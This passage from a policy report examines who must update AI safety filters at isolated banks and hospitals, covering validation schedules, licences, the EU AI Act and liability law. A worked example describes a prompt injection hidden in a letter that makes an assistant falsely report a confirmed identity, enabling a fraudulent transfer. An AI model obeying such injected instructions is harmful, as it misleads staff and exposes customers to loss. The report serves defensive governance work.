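| AI risk guidelines, Singapore | No, but MAS can consider compliance when it assesses a firm's risk | Apply from October 2027 and October 2028 |
| DORA, European Union | Yes, by law | Weekly scans and yearly tests of important systems; firms set their own patch deadlines |
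| Payment card standard | Yes, by contract | Automatic anti-malware updates; critical patches within one month |

### Validation can delay a fix

Validating every new version in full would make frequent updates almost pointless. Suppose a vendor releases a retrained filter every 30 days and needs four days to build it. If the bank takes 45 days to validate and install each version, a fix for a new threat takes an average of 64 days: 15 until the next build starts, 4 to build the filter, and 45 to validate and install it. The validators would also have to start on the next version before finishing the current one. If the acceptance test described earlier let the bank install the filter in three days, the average would fall to 22 days.

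Much of a full validation covers questions whose answers stay the same when the vendor retrains the same model, such as whether this kind of filter suits the assistant. The acceptance test checks for the problems that retraining is most likely to cause, such as a large jump in false alarms, which a bank could detect within an hour.

The American guidance says validation generally comes before a model's first use, but allows exceptions, for example for urgent business needs. In those cases, the bank should tell users about the model's limits and add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A jailbreak that works on the bank's assistant seems a good reason for an exception, although the guidance doesn't mention security threats. SS1/23 also allows temporary exceptions, with approval.

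While a bank validates a new filter, it can also run the old one alongside it and block whatever either one flags. A bank couldn't combine two credit models this way if they gave the same customer different scores.

### Sorting updates by size

A bank could give small updates a quick check and save full validation for large ones. Here is one possible scheme:

| Size | Example | Check before use | Time allowed |
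|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A text rule against one new jailbreak | Run it on stored harmless prompts | Same day |
| Small | The same model retrained on new attacks | Acceptance test | Three days |
| Medium | A new harm category or rewritten policy | Acceptance test and independent review | Two weeks |
| Large | A different base model, or opening the assistant to customers | Full validation | 45 days |

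An urgent rule should expire after two weeks unless someone independent has reviewed it. Otherwise the bank could collect dozens of rules that nobody has checked properly, each blocking a few harmless prompts.

The bank should check the vendor's description of how large an update is. It can run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 harmless prompts and count how many decisions change. If each version blocks 20 prompts, both have a false alarm rate of 1%. But if they block entirely different prompts, 40 decisions have changed, and staff who had no trouble with the old filter may find their questions blocked. The bank could treat any update that changes more than 1% of decisions as medium, however the vendor describes it.

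Small losses can add up over many updates, so staff should compare each version with both the one it replaces and the last one that was fully validated. A total drop of two percentage points in the detection rate since the last full validation, for example, could trigger a new one.

Supervisors already accept this kind of sorting for some of a bank's most important models. Since 2014, EU rules have required banks to get a supervisor's permission for larger changes to the models they use to calculate capital, but only to report smaller ones, some of them after the change. No such formal system exists for safety filters, but it would be odd for supervisors to require full validation of every filter update when they don't require prior approval for every change to a capital model.

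The American guidance also supports sorting updates, since it lets the timing and depth of validation depend on how often and how much a model changes. The 2024 EU regulation lets firms make emergency changes under safeguards and document and approve them afterwards. Singapore may be stricter if it treats each retrained filter as a new deployment that needs an independent review. But its draft dealt with changes to deployed AI separately, which suggests a lighter check may be enough for small updates.

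None of these texts approves a particular scheme for safety filters. There is little public evidence of how supervisors would judge one, partly because US bank examination findings are generally confidential. A bank that plans to install filter updates after a three-day test should therefore show its supervisor the written scheme before needing to use it.

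## Who is responsible for keeping the filter current

Most of the rules for hospitals and banks cover how to handle an update once it exists, but they rarely specify who has to make it. If a hospital downloads a free guard model, perhaps nobody has a duty to retrain it.

### What each party can see and change

Five parties could share the work. A developer trains the main model, and a publisher releases the filter. An integrator combines the two into a product and sells it. The deployer uses the product, and a supervisor, such as a bank regulator, oversees the deployer. One organisation can have several of these roles. For example, Meta develops main models and publishes Llama Guard, and a hospital that builds an assistant from free parts is both integrator and deployer.

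Once a site has copied a model's parameters, the publisher can't change or withdraw that copy.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change at an isolated site |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the main model | Attacks on its hosted services, published research | Nothing directly, but it can release a new model |
| Publisher of the filter | Published attacks, failures that users report | Nothing directly, but it can release a new version |
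| Integrator | Failures at all its customers, if they report them | The version it supplies, once the site installs it |
| Deployer | Every local prompt and every block | Version, threshold, policy and main model |
| Supervisor | Records and incident reports from many deployers | Nothing directly, but it may be able to order the deployer to act |

The deployer has the most control over the filter but usually knows the least about new attacks. Its logs contain the attacks that got through, but these are hard to find among thousands of harmless prompts. The publisher of a free filter often can't warn deployers because it doesn't know who is running a copy.

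### What the licences promise

None of the licences for three widely used guard models promises an update:

| Filter | Licence | Promised updates | End-of-support date | Where to report failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Community License | None | None | Meta's issue tracker, feedback form and bug bounty |
| Qwen3Guard | Apache 2.0 | None | None | Public project pages |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 | None | None | Public project pages |

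Both licences provide the model "as is", without warranties. Meta invites reports but doesn't commit to releasing a new version in response. These terms are normal for free software.

Apache 2.0 lets anyone who redistributes the model sell support or a warranty, but only on their own behalf. An integrator could promise a hospital monthly updates to Qwen3Guard, but it couldn't commit Alibaba to making them, so the integrator would need the staff and data to retrain the model itself.

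European deployers should also check whether they may use Llama Guard 4. In its acceptable use policy for Llama 4, Meta does not license the multimodal models to companies based in the EU, although they may use products that contain them. Llama Guard 4 processes images as well as text, so the restriction appears to cover it. An EU bank may need to get this filter through an integrator based outside the EU.

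### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most duties on the provider. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that answers staff questions about customer accounts probably isn't high-risk.

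Those duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before its deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Retraining the same filter probably isn't a significant design change, but replacing it with a different kind might be, so the exemption could discourage some providers from making large improvements to old systems.

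Once the duties apply, the provider must monitor the system's performance throughout its lifetime. *Article 72* in the European Commission's edition lets the provider use data from deployers, but an air-gapped hospital sends none unless staff export it. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and that guidance could explain what providers should do about isolated sites.

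*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, also requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance.

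The duty to follow instructions could matter most for updates. The Act sets no update interval, but a provider's instructions could require deployers to install each filter version within 30 days. A hospital that ignored this requirement would probably break both the law and its contract.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under *Article 25* in the European Commission's edition, a deployer can take on the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's purpose.

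| What a bank does | Does it become the provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|
| Installs a filter update that the provider planned for | No |
| Never updates the filter in its credit-scoring system | No |
| Replaces that filter with another guard model | Possibly, if this affects compliance |
| Sells the credit-scoring system under its own name | Yes |
| Adapts a general assistant to score loan applicants | Yes |

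The third row is the hardest to judge. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, lists replaced guardrails, reconfigured filters and new safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance. It suggests that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial. Until the Commission does so, a bank that replaces an outdated filter on its own initiative takes a legal risk that it would avoid by keeping the old one. The bank can reduce this risk by asking the provider to include filter replacements and threshold changes in the original assessment.

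The test for substantial modification also can't detect a filter that becomes outdated because attacks have changed. The system itself hasn't changed, so only monitoring can reveal the problem.

CERRE describes a related problem in a hospital that connects four AI systems from different vendors. When one vendor makes a planned update to a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, a ward alarm that relies on those scores becomes less accurate, though nobody has changed the alarm. An output filter could also become less accurate after a planned update to the main model, so the contracts should state who retests the filter.

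A separate rule covers changes to general-purpose models, such as the main model in an assistant. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says that under the Commission's 2025 guidance, the modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and then has duties only for the modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the threshold as a modification that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters will use far less, but the change could still be a substantial modification of a high-risk system.

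### Free filters inside high-risk products

The AI Act generally exempts free and open-source AI systems, unless they are supplied as high-risk systems (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An integrator therefore can't avoid the high-risk duties by building its product from free and open-source parts.

It also can't rely on much help from the filter's publisher. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system normally has to agree in writing what information and technical help it will give, and since the July amendment it can be fined for not doing so. Publishers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A guard model that only labels text probably isn't a general-purpose model, even if its publisher built it from one. Meta might not qualify for the exemption, because its licence restricts some uses and may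 not count as open source.

Some filters could be high-risk systems themselves. The amended Act defines a safety component partly by whether it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A filter that stops a ward assistant from giving dangerous drug advice could fit this definition, while one that blocks profanity probably wouldn't. If a filter is a high-risk safety component of a medical device and the device's manufacturer sells both under its own name, the manufacturer counts as the filter's provider.

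The amended Act's rule on sexual images comes closest to requiring up-to-date safeguards. From 2 December 2026, it bans supplying a system that could foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. These must also correct observed or reported misuse. Under the amendment's introductory text, filters are one possible safeguard, and safeguards should match the state of the art. The expected safeguards also depend on how the provider released the system, so a provider may have to do less about open-source copies it no longer controls. A bank's text-only assistant is unlikely to fall under this rule.

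### A support period for software

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires an end-of-support date, which the free licences lack. It covers commercial software that can connect to a device or network, which includes most products that end up on an air-gapped network. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own rules. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to NASK's *EU Regulation 2024/2847* (2024).

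The manufacturer must support a product for at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less time, and tell buyers the month and year when support ends. During that period, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay, generally supply security updates free of charge, and explain what users should do. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, which helps isolated sites that update late.

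The law is less clear on whether the manufacturer also has to retrain a safety filter. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A filter's failure to catch a prompt injection fits this definition fairly well, but its failure to catch a new slang term for gambling doesn't. A vendor could therefore patch its software for five years without retraining the filter. Buyers should ask for a separate date until which the vendor will keep training the filter on new attacks.

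The law does not cover free software that nobody supplies commercially, so a hospital that downloads such a filter gets no support period. It does get one if it buys the same filter as part of a commercial product, unless that product is a medical device.

### Liability for a missing update

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software and AI systems as products and lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to a filter sold in November 2026, even if the vendor later sends small updates.

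Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their control. The new directive limits this defence when the defect is a missing update needed to keep the product safe. The manufacturer can still defend itself if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

The directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates. A vendor can legally stop retraining its filter, but may have to pay if the outdated filter then causes an injury. A contract can't remove this liability to the injured person, so an "as is" clause wouldn't protect a vendor that the directive covers.

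An old filter also isn't defective just because a better version exists. The court would ask whether it provided the safety that people are entitled to expect. For products meant to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms, the court should consider whether they failed to prevent it. The same could apply to a safety filter, although people can't reasonably expect one to catch every attack.

The directive's biggest limit is the kind of harm it covers. It applies to death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not to purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. It could therefore help a patient who receives the wrong drug because a filter missed an attack, but not a bank customer who loses only money.

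Free software is exempt only if nobody developed or supplied it commercially. If an integrator builds such a filter into a product, an injured person can claim from the integrator but not from the filter's publisher. A hospital that assembles its own assistant could also be liable, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes organisations that develop a product for their own use, and commercial activity under the directive can include publicly funded services.

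### The American position

The United States has no general federal law that divides these duties, so they depend largely on contracts, state law and the sector rules for hospitals and banks. Courts usually enforce "as is" clauses between businesses. They have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot app go ahead, but that early ruling didn't decide whether the company was liable.

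In a well-known American case of a missed update, the credit-reporting company Equifax learned in March 2017 of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free software package. A patch was available, but Equifax left one of its systems unpatched, and attackers stole data on about 147 million people. In 2019, the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal agencies and states. The settlement didn't involve the foundation that publishes Struts.

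Responsibility for an outdated safety filter would be harder to judge than in the Equifax case. Equifax had an official warning about one specific flaw, whereas a retrained filter may come with a vague note about improved detection. A court would find it easier to blame a deployer who had received a clear warning.

### Who should owe the updates

The main argument for making the publisher responsible is that it avoids duplicated work. Sangfor's automated process closed a typical gap in about 16 hours, while the same work by hand took staff at least 40. If 500 sites each closed the gap by hand, they would spend at least 20,000 staff hours on a job that one publisher could do once. The publisher also has the original training data, which outsiders rarely get.

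A duty to update free filters for years could persuade publishers to stop releasing them, leaving many hospitals with no filter they could afford. Publishers also can't make anyone install the updates. Requiring them only to state how long they plan to retrain a filter and to provide an address for reporting failures would avoid most of this problem and cost them very little. Publishers who charge for a filter should also have to update it.

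The deployer is best placed to know what the filter needs to do. It decides who uses the assistant and which documents enter the site, and nobody else can see the traffic on an air-gapped network. The deployer also chooses whether to install updates, so if it had no responsibility for keeping the filter current, even the best update could go uninstalled.

However, a hospital that can see the traffic may not recognise the attacks in it. It might wait years to collect as many jailbreaks as appeared in one week of the ten-month test. It can reasonably be expected to install updates promptly, run tests and report the failures it notices, but not to discover new attacks that the publisher has missed.

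An integrator sits between the two. It knows which main model and filter each customer uses, and it can combine failure reports from all of them. A contract can also give it deadlines that the law doesn't. For example, it could have to:

- warn the customer within three days of confirming a serious new threat;
- supply a retrained filter every month, with a list of the attacks it now covers;
- supply a dated set of test attacks every quarter;
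- give a year's notice before it stops retraining.

A contract offers only limited protection, because the integrator may go out of business or cap its liability at a year's fees. A small hospital has little power to negotiate, but hospitals could get better terms by buying together. They could also ask for the right to keep using the filter and its training tools if the integrator closes.

The last option is a shared body that collects new attacks and sends them to every vendor and deployer. Banks already share information about cyber threats through FS-ISAC, and hospitals do so through Health-ISAC. If one bank reported a jailbreak, the other members could test their own filters against it. A shared body would help air-gapped sites most, since they see so few attacks themselves.

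It would also create a valuable target. A leaked collection of working jailbreaks would be most dangerous to isolated sites, which install fixes last. The body could therefore send full attacks to vendors first and give deployers only warnings until a fix was available. Attackers could also submit poisoned examples, so the body should check reports before anyone trains on them. Hospitals would have to remove patient details before sending any reports.

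A shared body can't retrain or install a filter, so it would still need the other parties. The most workable division seems to be for the shared body to collect attacks, a paid vendor or integrator to turn them into updates, and the deployer to test and install the updates. The supervisor would check that the deployer has arranged this and follows through. A deployer who uses a free filter without an integrator would have to produce the updates itself or accept that the filter will become outdated.

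### A four-month-old threat at a bank

Suppose an EU bank runs an air-gapped assistant that summarises customers' letters. It bought the assistant from an integrator, which fine-tunes an open-weight guard model and has promised monthly updates. On 1 March 2028, researchers publish a new way to hide instructions in a document. The integrator releases a retrained filter on 29 March. The bank's policy allows 30 days to install ordinary updates, but nobody installs this one.

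On 1 July, a letter arrives that uses the published method. The filter misses it, and the assistant's summary wrongly states that the bank has already confirmed the sender's identity. An employee relies on this and sends €40,000 from a customer's account to a criminal.

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 29 March | 28 | The integrator was preparing the update |
| 29 March to 28 April | 30 | The bank was within its own deadline |
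| 28 April to 1 July | 64 | The bank was overdue |

The bank should first run the new filter on the letter. If the new filter also misses it, the late installation didn't cause the loss, although the bank still broke its own policy. If the new filter catches it, most of the responsibility is probably the bank's. EU financial rules required the bank to set its own update deadline and have a procedure for handling a missed one, so its supervisor could ask why neither worked.

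The integrator kept its promise of monthly updates. Even if the contract had required a fix within 14 days, missing that deadline by two weeks would have made no difference, because the attack came 94 days after the release. The integrator's position would be much weaker if it had put the file on a download page without telling the bank that the file protected against a serious threat. If the file counts as a security update, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send that information with it.

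The publisher of the original guard model probably had no obligation to the bank, since the model's licence didn't guarantee updates. The developer of the main model had no specific duty to protect this bank from the letter. The AI Act's high-risk duties wouldn't apply, because summarising letters isn't a high-risk use. They could apply if the assistant also assessed loan applicants.

The customer should get the money back from the bank, because EU payment law generally requires banks to refund payments that customers didn't authorise. The new product liability directive wouldn't cover the loss, because it is purely financial. The bank could try to recover some of the €40,000 from the integrator, but it would have to show that the integrator broke the contract and that the breach contributed to the loss.

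The bank could better defend the delay if it had tested the update in April and rejected it for blocking too many harmless letters. Even then, it would have needed to add another protection, such as a text rule against the new method or an employee checking identities without the assistant, rather than rely on the old filter alone for two more months.

The result could be different at a hospital. Suppose the same kind of letter causes an assistant to leave out a drug allergy, and a patient is injured. The directive covers this harm, but the integrator could defend itself by showing that the hospital hadn't installed an update it had supplied. The patient could still claim against the hospital under national law, and the hospital's delay wouldn't count as the patient's own negligence. If the integrator had never released a fix, it would lose that defence and might have to compensate the patient.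 If the hospital had built the assistant itself from free components, it might be liable both as the manufacturer and as the organisation treating the patient.
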